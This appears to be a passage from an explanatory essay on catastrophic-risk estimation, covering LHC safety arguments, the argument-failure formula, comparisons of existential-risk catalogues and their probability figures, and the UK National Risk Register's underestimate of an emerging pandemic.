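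Johnson thinks the series of replacements suggests that the physicists may have started from the answer they wanted. In 2010 John Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although he thought people had a right to see the arguments. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked in CERN's theory division. Their interest in the outcome makes it more likely that they would all overlook the same mistake, though it does not make the physics wrong.

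### The argument-failure formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the LHC to make a general point about very small probabilities. A published risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is such a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

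10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the exact number in the report hardly matters.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk of 1 in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The same two chances of 1 in 1,000 would barely change a published risk of 10 percent.

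Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. They suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the published figure at face value. The weighted average of their estimate and the published one is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the published risk.

### How often scientific work fails

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, any of which can fail. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

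The most telling case is the failed model behind Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. They had thought the lithium-7 in the fuel was nearly inert, so they left out a reaction in which neutrons split it and produce more material for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers knew the theory and knew that lives were at stake, but they missed a reaction, much as Rasmussen's team later missed branches in its fault trees.

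Rates of failure are harder to find. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large medical database, but a model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases. These figures are from 2008 or earlier, and none comes from risk assessments in physics.

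The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the yearly risk that Dar and colleagues calculated. Engineers on the LHC made a mistake of this kind. In 2007 a magnet unit failed in a test because of a simple imbalance of forces that, according to Johnson, four engineering reviews had missed.

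### A flawed argument and a real disaster

A mistake in a safety report, such as miscalculating the number of cosmic rays, does not make the danger real. The table therefore varies the chance of disaster if there is a flaw, while keeping the published risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
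| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The reply therefore succeeds only if the chance of disaster is extremely small even without the argument. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw in the argument was only 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument.

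That conclusion depends on what counts as a flaw. Most mistakes are harmless, and an error of a factor of two to four, like the one at Castle Bravo, would make no difference to a safety margin of a million. Rates of retraction and copying errors measure how often papers contain mistakes of any kind, so they should not be combined with a chance of disaster that applies only when the whole case for safety has collapsed. The history of the colliders supports this reply to some extent, since physicists found several gaps in the safety case, repaired them, and still judged the machines safe, but a group determined to find the machines safe would have produced the same history.

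Some critics object that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. A collider differs because physicists could describe a mechanism, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states the underlying rule that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Price admits that in practice people must rely on experts to decide which warnings deserve attention.

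### When a second argument helps

Another argument lowers the total if it can still hold when the first one fails. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and either is enough to keep the published risk at 1 in a billion. If their flaws are independent, both fail with a probability of 1 in a million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster after that, the total is

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

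or 1 in 500 million. But if one flaw in ten in the first argument comes with a flaw in the second, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the total rises to about 1 in 10 million. This is the mistake of treating neighbouring control rods as independent, transferred from machinery to reasoning.

The LHC's black hole arguments do well by this test. The second argument is strongest when the first fails, because the physics that would stop a black hole from evaporating should also stop it from losing its charge. The third uses observations of stars and does not require black holes to decay or stay charged. All three could still share a mistake if the same small group of physicists checked them, which is why Kent had proposed a separate team to look for faults.

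The case against strangelets at the LHC also improved. When Dar and colleagues applied their supernova argument to the LHC's collisions of lead nuclei, the safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, so the argument limited the risk only to about 1 in 10,000 per year. By 2008, Ellis and colleagues could use measurements from RHIC. The particles produced there fitted a simple model based on temperature and density, and under that model the LHC should make fewer strangelets than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all. This evidence doesn't depend on supernovae, so a mistake about them would not weaken it.

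## Scholarly catalogues of existential risk from 1996 to 2025

Most general catalogues of existential risk compiled by scholars since the 1990s mention particle collider accidents, usually among the minor entries. Compilers have to judge hazards from physics, biology, computing and politics side by side, so they cannot study each one as closely as a physicist might study strangelets. This section compares six of these catalogues by the hazards they name, the hazards they drop, and the probability they leave for hazards nobody has thought of.

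### Six lists in thirty years

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie asked only what could make humans extinct. Bostrom's 2002 article added the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković added disasters that humanity would survive. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which they hoped would move political and business leaders to act. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book for the general public, gives a probability for each risk it lists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reviews the academic literature and returns to Leslie's narrower question.

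In the table, "no" means that a hazard has no entry or chapter of its own, and "minor" means that Ord discusses it briefly under "other" risks.

| Hazard | Leslie 1996 | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom and Ćirković 2008 | Pamlin and Armstrong 2015 | Ord 2020 | Ó hÉigeartaigh 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Asteroids and comets | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
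| Natural pandemics | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineered pathogens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Artificial intelligence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climate change | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Supervolcanoes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Environmental damage | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exploding stars | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
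| Physics experiments | yes | yes | yes | no | minor | yes |
| Nanotechnology | yes | ranked first | yes | yes | minor | one sentence |
| Permanent tyranny or misrule | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hostile aliens | yes | yes | no | no | minor | no |
| Our world is a simulation and someone turns it off | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Residual category | "something-we-know-not-what" | "something unforeseen" | no | 0.1 percent | 1 in 30 | no number |

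The first six hazards are on every list. Many of the gaps further down come from the compilers' rules for inclusion, not from new evidence. Pamlin and Armstrong left out hazards that nobody can prevent or soften, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst, because they wanted to promote action. That is reasonable in a guide for decision-makers, but it makes the estimate of total risk slightly too low. Ó hÉigeartaigh omits tyranny because people can live under a tyrant indefinitely without going extinct.

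Inclusion on a list is also weaker evidence of existential risk than it seems. Natural pandemics are on all six lists, but Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for natural disease alone to cause human extinction. He thinks it could contribute alongside other disasters.

### How nanotechnology faded

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every thousand seconds, there would be 2³⁶ machines, about 69 billion, after ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines might consume the biosphere if they escaped and could feed on living things. People soon called this disaster "grey goo".

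Leslie listed nanotechnology as a risk in 1996. In 2002 Bostrom split it into two risks, ranking deliberate misuse first among all sudden disasters and accidental grey goo several places lower. In 2004 Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix, argued that useful nanotechnology would not need replicators that could survive in the wild, which would be hard to build and have no commercial use. A fixed factory supplied with special chemicals could do the work instead. They were more worried about cheap new weapons. Nanotechnology weapons were still listed first in the results table of a 2008 Oxford survey, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*.

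Pamlin and Armstrong, who thank Drexler for his help, still ranked nanotechnology level with synthetic biology in 2015. Ord placed it among his "other" risks in 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave it one sentence in 2025, describing "atomically precise manufacturing" as an undeveloped technology that has raised concerns.

Engineering arguments, some of them from Drexler, who had raised the alarm, persuaded most people that an accidental grey goo was unlikely. Nobody refuted the worry about nanotechnology weapons in the same way. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible, Drexler disagreed, and nobody built one in the following two decades. People compiling lists of risks turned to technologies that were advancing faster. Physicists could rule out ignition of the atmosphere because they had calculated that it could not happen, but nanotechnology weapons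 became less prominent mainly because the technology did not arrive. They might have to return to the lists if it does.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Rumtin Sepasspour examined 31 books and 7 reports for *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group. The hazards that appeared most often in these works were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. This agreement would be strong evidence that the list contains the main hazards if the 38 works had been compiled independently, but it would add little if their lists had all been copied from the same few books.

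Statisticians have a formula for such cases. If n opinions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 38 works and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for catalogues of risk, but there is evidence that it is not small.

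Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a database for every document that used the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cited the same works and found ten relevant groups, all of which had at least some references in common. The most prominent works in the field, by citations and the database's relevance score, were Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 book and *The Precipice*, which are three of the six catalogues in the table. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 percent of the publications, and many of the most prolific worked at four small institutes.

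The compilers also know one another. Bostrom, Armstrong, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Bostrom, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped with Pamlin and Armstrong's report. Pamlin and Armstrong drew up their list by searching the literature and looking at the priorities of leading organisations. They then held two workshops, one at the institute and one at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants added one entry, the collapse of the global economic or social system, and removed none.

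Researchers would cite the same works even if they were all right, so shared references don't show that the catalogues are wrong. Agreement between catalogues is stronger evidence for some hazards than for others. Asteroids and ecological collapse are both among Sepasspour's eight hazards, but Jehn and colleagues found hardly any research on either in this literature. Compilers take these entries from astronomers and ecologists, who gathered their evidence for other reasons. About a quarter of the field's publications each year are about AI, and much of the early argument that it could end humanity came from the compilers and their colleagues. Many computer scientists now share the worry, but they did not reach it independently of that argument.

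### The same hazards with different numbers

The compilers gave different probabilities even though they belonged to the same circle. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) collected the estimates scattered through Pamlin and Armstrong's report. The table below compares them with Ord's, which cover the next 100 years.

| Hazard | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord | Ord's figure as a multiple of theirs |
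|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Climate change | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 330 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 330 |
| AI | 0 to 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 or more |
| Unknown or unforeseen | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 | 33 |

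The estimates are close only for asteroids, which astronomers can count. They also overlap for AI, but only because Pamlin and Armstrong gave a range wide enough to include almost any opinion. For engineered pathogens, estimates from people who had worked in the same building differed by a factor of more than 300.

Different definitions explain little of this. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", which they defined as the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering without recovery. Ord's existential catastrophe covers much the same outcomes. Pamlin and Armstrong also defined a lower threshold, a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. Quoting the probability of crossing that threshold as a probability of extinction greatly overstates the risk of extinction.

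The disagreement over supervolcanoes is about what share of super-eruptions would be terminal. At Rougier's rate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years, the chance of one in a century is about 0.6 percent. Ord's figure then implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would be terminal, and Pamlin and Armstrong's that about one in 20,000 would be. Geologists can narrow the estimate of how often super-eruptions happen, but ash layers don't show what share would be terminal. Both figures are compatible with humanity's long survival. Ord's three natural hazards (asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars) add up to about 1 in 10,000 per century, just under the limit of 1 in 8,700 that follows from the record of the genus *Homo*. If the risk were above that limit, the genus would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long.

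### How much they leave for the unknown

Leslie thought that humanity might well face a severe risk that nobody could yet name, "a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole", but he did not estimate its probability separately. He put the total risk of extinction at 30 percent over five centuries, or about 7 percent per century at a constant rate. Bostrom included a catch-all category in 2002 because he thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined every significant risk.

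Ord puts the risk from human-made hazards that nobody has foreseen ("unforeseen anthropogenic risks") at 1 in 30 this century. All his entries add up to 19 percent, and this one makes up about 18 percent of that sum. He gives another 1 in 50 to "other" human-made risks, which he names but does not estimate individually. Together, these two entries make up 28 percent of the sum.

Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1 percent for "unknown consequences" is far below Ord's figure, but it is about three times the sum of their other numbered risks, excluding AI. Ord's figure is only 0.6 times the sum of his other risks, also excluding AI. The comparison depends heavily on that exclusion. Unknown consequences make up 77 percent of Pamlin and Armstrong's total if AI risk is at the bottom of their range, and 1 percent if it is at the top. Three of their entries, including ecological catastrophe,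 have no number. They called their figures "placeholder estimates" and planned to replace them with better ones.

Pamlin and Armstrong also filled the category partly with hazards they could name. Vice lists some of their examples, including a video game so addictive that players die rather than stop, animals that experimenters make more intelligent than humans, and deadly aliens. These hazards are not unknown in the sense of Kaplan and Garrick's residual. Pamlin and Armstrong reasoned that many risks, each extremely unlikely, could add up to a significant one.

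Dickens found no other numerical estimates of unknown risks in a 2018 survey of the literature or in a later database. A reader replied that estimates based on the Doomsday Argument, which had drawn Leslie to the subject, implicitly cover unknown risks. The argument treats a person's place in the order of all human births as a random draw. If trillions of people were still to be born, being among the first hundred billion or so would be surprising, so humanity will probably die out before that many are born. Such an estimate includes every cause of extinction, so subtracting the known risks leaves the unknown ones. But philosophers dispute the argument even more than they dispute the survivors' bias in records of eruptions, and Dickens does not trust it.

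### A list drawn up in 1930

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks readers to imagine that the scientific establishment of 1930 had compiled a list of existential risks for the next hundred years. The list would have omitted nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. It would also have omitted engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering came decades later, and artificial intelligence, which scientists did not seriously discuss until the 1950s. A Swedish chemist had calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, but few people regarded this as a danger before the 1980s.

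Ord's figures give a rough measure of how much risk a list from 1930 would have missed. Such a list could have included asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars, natural disease and perhaps environmental damage. Together these account for less than 1 percent of the probability Ord gives to hazards with their own entries. By this standard, a compiler in 1930 should have put more than 99 percent of the risk in the residual category. Ord puts 18 percent there, so he must think that people can now foresee hazards much better than they could in 1930.

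There are reasons to agree with him. Nobody studied existential risk in 1930, whereas Leslie's list included AI and nanotechnology long before either could have done harm on that scale. The test is also partly circular, because it uses the estimates in a new list to judge the old one, and most of those estimates concern disasters that have not happened. Nearly a hundred years have passed since 1930 without an existential catastrophe. A list from 1930 would clearly have omitted the hazards that governments and scientists later had to deal with, but nobody can say how much it would have underestimated the risk.

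Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century except a very large asteroid or comet. If so, a short list written in 1930 would have covered the dangers of the time and missed only later ones. Dickens similarly separates unknown risks that may already be possible, as nuclear winter was for almost forty years before anyone noticed, from those that depend on technology that does not exist yet. More research might reveal the first kind but would be less useful for predicting the second.

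### The case for worse surprises

Dickens saw a pattern in Ord's table. Natural hazards have the lowest probabilities, hazards that people created in the twentieth century have higher ones, and those that depend on future technology have the highest. If the pattern continues, hazards that nobody has discovered could be more dangerous than any in the table. Émile Torres had made a related argument in 2015, in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*. Climate change was an unintended side effect of technology, and Torres expected more powerful technologies to have more destructive side effects.

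Dickens put his confidence in the argument at no more than 50 percent. One weakness is that the pattern exists only in one author's opinions, since no existential catastrophe has occurred in any of the three groups. Another is a selection effect. When a newly proposed hazard turns out to be minor, as grey goo seems to have done, compilers drop it or move it to "other", but they keep minor natural hazards because these are well documented. The recent entries that remain are therefore the alarming ones, even if most new hazards turn out to be harmless.

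Stefan Schubert, replying to Dickens, suggested that few risks are truly unknown because Ord's categories are so broad that even a strange new use of AI would come under AI. Some people before 1930 had imagined dangers that the scientific establishment, as Ord describes it, would not have listed. In a 1924 essay, Winston Churchill wondered about a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and about diseases that armies might deliberately prepare and spread. By the end of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots have killed nearly all of humanity. Someone could therefore have written a list that included new bombs, man-made plagues and rebellious machines.

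But a list made complete by broad categories is too vague to guide policy or estimates. Churchill could not have told a government how large the bomb would be or which materials to control, and an entry for "new weapons" gives no basis for a probability. Listing nuclear war did not reveal nuclear winter either. Dickens tried to draw up a complete set of categories but gave up after about a dozen, such as "global loss of motivation to reproduce", because they were too vague to estimate and a more detailed set would have been too long to finish.

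Ord suggested in an interview that people may overestimate hazards they do not yet understand. Somebody who had just learned about asteroids might think them a likely cause of extinction, until they considered that humanity had survived 2,000 centuries without such an impact. New technologies have no such record to lower a first estimate. Dickens was not persuaded, because he thinks that today's technology makes most of human history a poor guide and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Among the hazards already discussed, estimates fell for large asteroids, grey goo and colliders but rose for super-eruptions and, after 1982, for nuclear war. These changes are too mixed to justify discounting estimates for new hazards by a standard amount.

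Ord's main reason for not giving unforeseen risks a higher probability was that he expected safeguards to improve, since governments may take such dangers more seriously by the time a new technology arrives. This would not help against a hazard that is already possible but unnoticed. The improvement also depends on somebody building the safeguards, and Dickens points out that unknown risks could turn out to be small because of work done on them today.

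The only objection Dickens found compelling is that AI would matter more than unknown risks, whether it turned out well or badly. A machine more intelligent than people could take control of the future, which few other inventions could do, and one that shared human aims might prevent most other catastrophes.

### Drawing balls from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and no black one so far, but people cannot put a ball back because they cannot forget an invention.

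Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have been able to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could release the same energy with glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have known beforehand that this was impossible. If it had been possible, cities could not have survived without extremely strict policing, because a few people in any large population want to cause mass destruction. Humanity avoided this outcome because of physics rather than careful planning.

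The urn suggests a calculation, although Bostrom does not offer one. Suppose all balls are equally likely to come out, and that before the first draw every proportion of black balls seemed equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is

m / (n + m + 1)

The chance of a black ball among the next 100 inventions is almost 50 percent after 100 safe inventions, about 9 percent after 1,000, and 1 percent after 10,000. These figures depend on what counts as one invention, and there is no natural unit. The plough and the hydrogen bomb would each count as one draw, although only the hydrogen bomb could have been much evidence about the danger of the next weapon. If inventions become more powerful over time, the early safe ones are weak evidence about later ones.

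The urn metaphor is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a source of numbers. It shows why a good record with past inventions does not make the next one safe, and it covers hazards that no one compiling a list could name, but it does not show that the urn contains a black ball.

### Where the probabilities come from

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind published probabilities in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). They found methods of many kinds, including extrapolation from past events, simple mathematical models, fault trees, large scientific simulations, the opinions of single authors and the combined opinions of groups. They compared them by four standards:

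- how rigorous the method is
- how well it handles uncertainty
- whether researchers with little money can use it
- how useful the result is for policy and for explaining the risk to others.

No method was best by all four criteria. An author's own opinion takes almost no effort to give and can cover any hazard, but nobody else can reproduce it. A fault tree makes the reasoning visible, but takes a great deal of work to build. Beard and colleagues complained mainly that scholars of existential risk often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better applications existed. Once such a number appears in a few well-known works, readers may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

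One catalogue can combine several of these methods. Ord's probability for asteroids comes from counts of real objects and their calculated orbits. For AI, he started from the view among experts that machines had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His final figure of 1 in 10 implies a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if such machines arrive, which is his own judgement. Ord wrote that all his figures show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. If every entry were wrong in the same direction by up to that factor, the sum could be anywhere from 6 to 57 percent.

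Ord's figures also include a forecast of how people will respond. His overall estimate is 1 in 6 because he expects humanity to take the risks more seriously than it does now. Without that improvement, he would have said about 1 in 3. Two researchers could therefore agree about the hazards and still publish totals that differ by a factor of two because they expect different responses.

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that robust probabilities are very difficult to estimate because some of the events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some involve several hazards acting together. He thinks that technologies which do not exist yet may well be the greatest direct risk of extinction, which would make his residual category as large as any named hazard. He gives no probabilities of his own, so nobody can later check this judgement against a number.

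### Thorstad's objections and Ord's revisions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that several of Ord's figures are too high. On climate change, he objects that Ord examines the ways warming might destroy humanity, finds each very unlikely, and still gives a total risk of 1 in 1,000. Thorstad asks what supports that figure if no particular route does. He also thinks Ord offers too little evidence for putting the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30, since a pathogen would have to reach almost every community on Earth and kill nearly everyone it infected.

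Other researchers have also given lower estimates. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from an engineered pathogen alone extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Snyder-Beattie was Ord's colleague and co-author.

Arguments against complete extinction do not settle the question, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse without recovery. He also meant his figures to include routes that nobody has identified, which cannot be ruled out by searching the known ones. But unidentified routes could be used to justify almost any probability, whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and the reader has no means of choosing between them. People who study biological weapons add that they cannot publish the most worrying scenarios, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

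Accepting both criticisms, by lowering climate change to zero and engineered pandemics to Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 10,000, would still leave Ord's entries adding up to about 16 percent, because most of the remaining risk comes from AI and the two catch-all categories. Thorstad has also criticised the arguments for high AI risk, and he worries more generally that the largest numbers belong to the hazards that are hardest to examine. Ord's table has that pattern. It could mean that people overestimate what they cannot measure, or that the greatest dangers are new, and the table alone cannot show which.

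In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, partly because the highest emissions had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. His view of climate risk therefore moved closer to Thorstad's because of new evidence, not because he accepted that his original figure had been too high.

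### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the way scholars decide what belongs on a list. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp ask how much potential must be lost, how permanent the loss must be, and who decides what that potential is. A future without advanced technology would be a catastrophe for someone who hopes humanity will settle other planets, but perhaps not for someone who mainly values equality or freedom. Two careful compilers could therefore apply the same definition and produce different lists.

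They also doubt that anyone can separate existential hazards from merely catastrophic ones. They see little reason to trust a claim that a particular disaster would or would not permanently change humanity's course, when economists struggle to predict national income a year ahead. They reject the usual procedure of asking whether each hazard, taken alone, could kill everyone, because the harm also depends on how vulnerable societies are and how they respond. They think this procedure favours speculative hazards such as AI over climate change, because people can imagine a machine with whatever powers extinction requires, whereas claims about warming are limited by far more data.

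One of their examples is Ord's estimate for AI, which drew on a survey of machine learning researchers. They question whether such a survey can show that AI is an existential risk at all. They also note that Ord recommended AI safety research instead of slower AI development, and they take this to show that the analysis involves values as well as numbers.

They propose studying the chance of global catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of humanity's future, and letting a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking. The separation would immediately help readers, because journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also includes existential catastrophes that people survive.

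Their criticism of the definition is weaker for extinction, as they partly concede, because people with very different values can agree that extinction would be terrible and can agree on whether it has happened. The hazards at the top of most lists are there mainly because they might kill everyone. Studying one hazard at a time is a simplification, but *The Precipice* and similar works can add interactions afterwards, and Ord does discuss factors, such as war between great powers, that make several risks worse. More complex models would also need more inputs that nobody has measured.

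If people from more countries and professions helped write a catalogue, they might name hazards that a small group in Oxford had missed, and they have as much right as anyone to decide which dangers are acceptable. But they would have no better data on how often an engineered pathogen might escape or whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild.

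## The UK National Risk Register before and after COVID-19

Government risk lists draw on far more people than the small circle of scholars that Cremer and Kemp criticised. In Britain, officials from many departments work with the intelligence agencies and outside scientists on a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the country. Since 2008 the government has also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. COVID-19 was an unusually clear test of this work. Officials completed an edition of the classified assessment in 2019, with two entries for new human diseases, and the virus reached Britain early in 2020.

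### How the register is made

Every hazard has an owner, usually the department that would deal with it. Owners propose hazards, and a cross-government steering group decides which to include. The COVID-19 inquiry released the guidance for the 2019 assessment from the Cabinet Office (2024), which coordinates the process. For an accident or natural hazard, owners generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. (The guidance wrongly gives this as 0.00001 percent instead of 0.001 percent.) For an attack, they needed credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out.

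The steering group also asked whether a scenario had consequences that no other entry covered. It could leave out a hazard if a more likely one would do similar damage. Officials wanted a representative selection of emergencies because they plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or power cuts. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) states that the list is not exhaustive.

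The owner then writes a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of the hazard that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3*, which covers the 2015 method, describes it as a challenging version of the event that remains "after highly implausible scenarios are excluded". Deciding how much to exclude requires judgement.

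Owners score the harm in this scenario on many indicators, such as deaths, economic cost and loss of water. Officials combine these into an impact score from 1 to 5. Likelihood scores also run from 1 (below 0.2 percent) to 5 (above 25 percent). In the current edition, likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for attacks. The two scores place the hazard on a grid. In 2019, the grid helped officials decide whether a hazard needed its own plan or could share a generic one.

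The grid hides large differences in severity. In the 2022 assessment, which the inquiry also obtained from the Cabinet Office, a pandemic with about 840,000 deaths scored 5 for impact. An outbreak with up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal, scored 4. Deaths are only one part of the score, but the pandemic scored just one point higher despite causing about 1,700 times as many deaths. Since 5 is the maximum, a disaster that killed half the population would also score 5.

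### Two entries for new diseases

From 2005 until COVID-19, officials rated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the UK. They listed emerging infectious diseases (new or newly recognised infections) separately. The first three rows of the table use figures from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024.

| Assessment | Pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
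|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths (influenza) | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths (influenza) | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths (influenza) | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2022 | 840,000 deaths (any pathogen) | 500 deaths, 2,000 cases |

By the end of 2023, COVID-19 had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. That is over a thousand times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease but less than a third of the figure for influenza.

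In the 2016 entries, also from the Cabinet Office, officials had high confidence in their assessment of influenza. But they warned that a new strain could be both very transmissible and very severe, so a pandemic much worse than their worst case was possible. They had low confidence in their assessment of emerging diseases, but still expected cases only among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, and thought a wider threat from sustained spread was unlikely.

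By 2019, officials were less sure than three years earlier about how an emerging disease would spread. *What does the leaked report tell us about the UK's pandemic preparations?*, a press article archived by News Sniffer, reported that the 2019 entry described sustained human transmission of an emerging airborne disease as possible. The worst case was still 200 deaths and a cost of £7.5 billion, mainly from lost tourism. The New Statesman (2020) reported that officials had considered a coronavirus outbreak specifically and judged it potentially less damaging than pandemic influenza.

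### Where the error lay

In the 2019 scenario, officials underestimated deaths entirely because they underestimated how far such a disease would spread. They expected a couple of thousand cases, but COVID-19 infected tens of millions. They also overestimated how deadly the disease would be, which partly offset the error. Roughly one patient in ten died in their scenario, while COVID-19 killed about one in a hundred of the people it infected in the first wave.

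Officials had based their expectations about spread on SARS, a coronavirus that infected just over 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. People with SARS were most infectious after they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared. In February 2013 the health department's committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that another emerging respiratory disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless used SARS as the only basis for its worst case, and the register included a number that the experts had declined to give.

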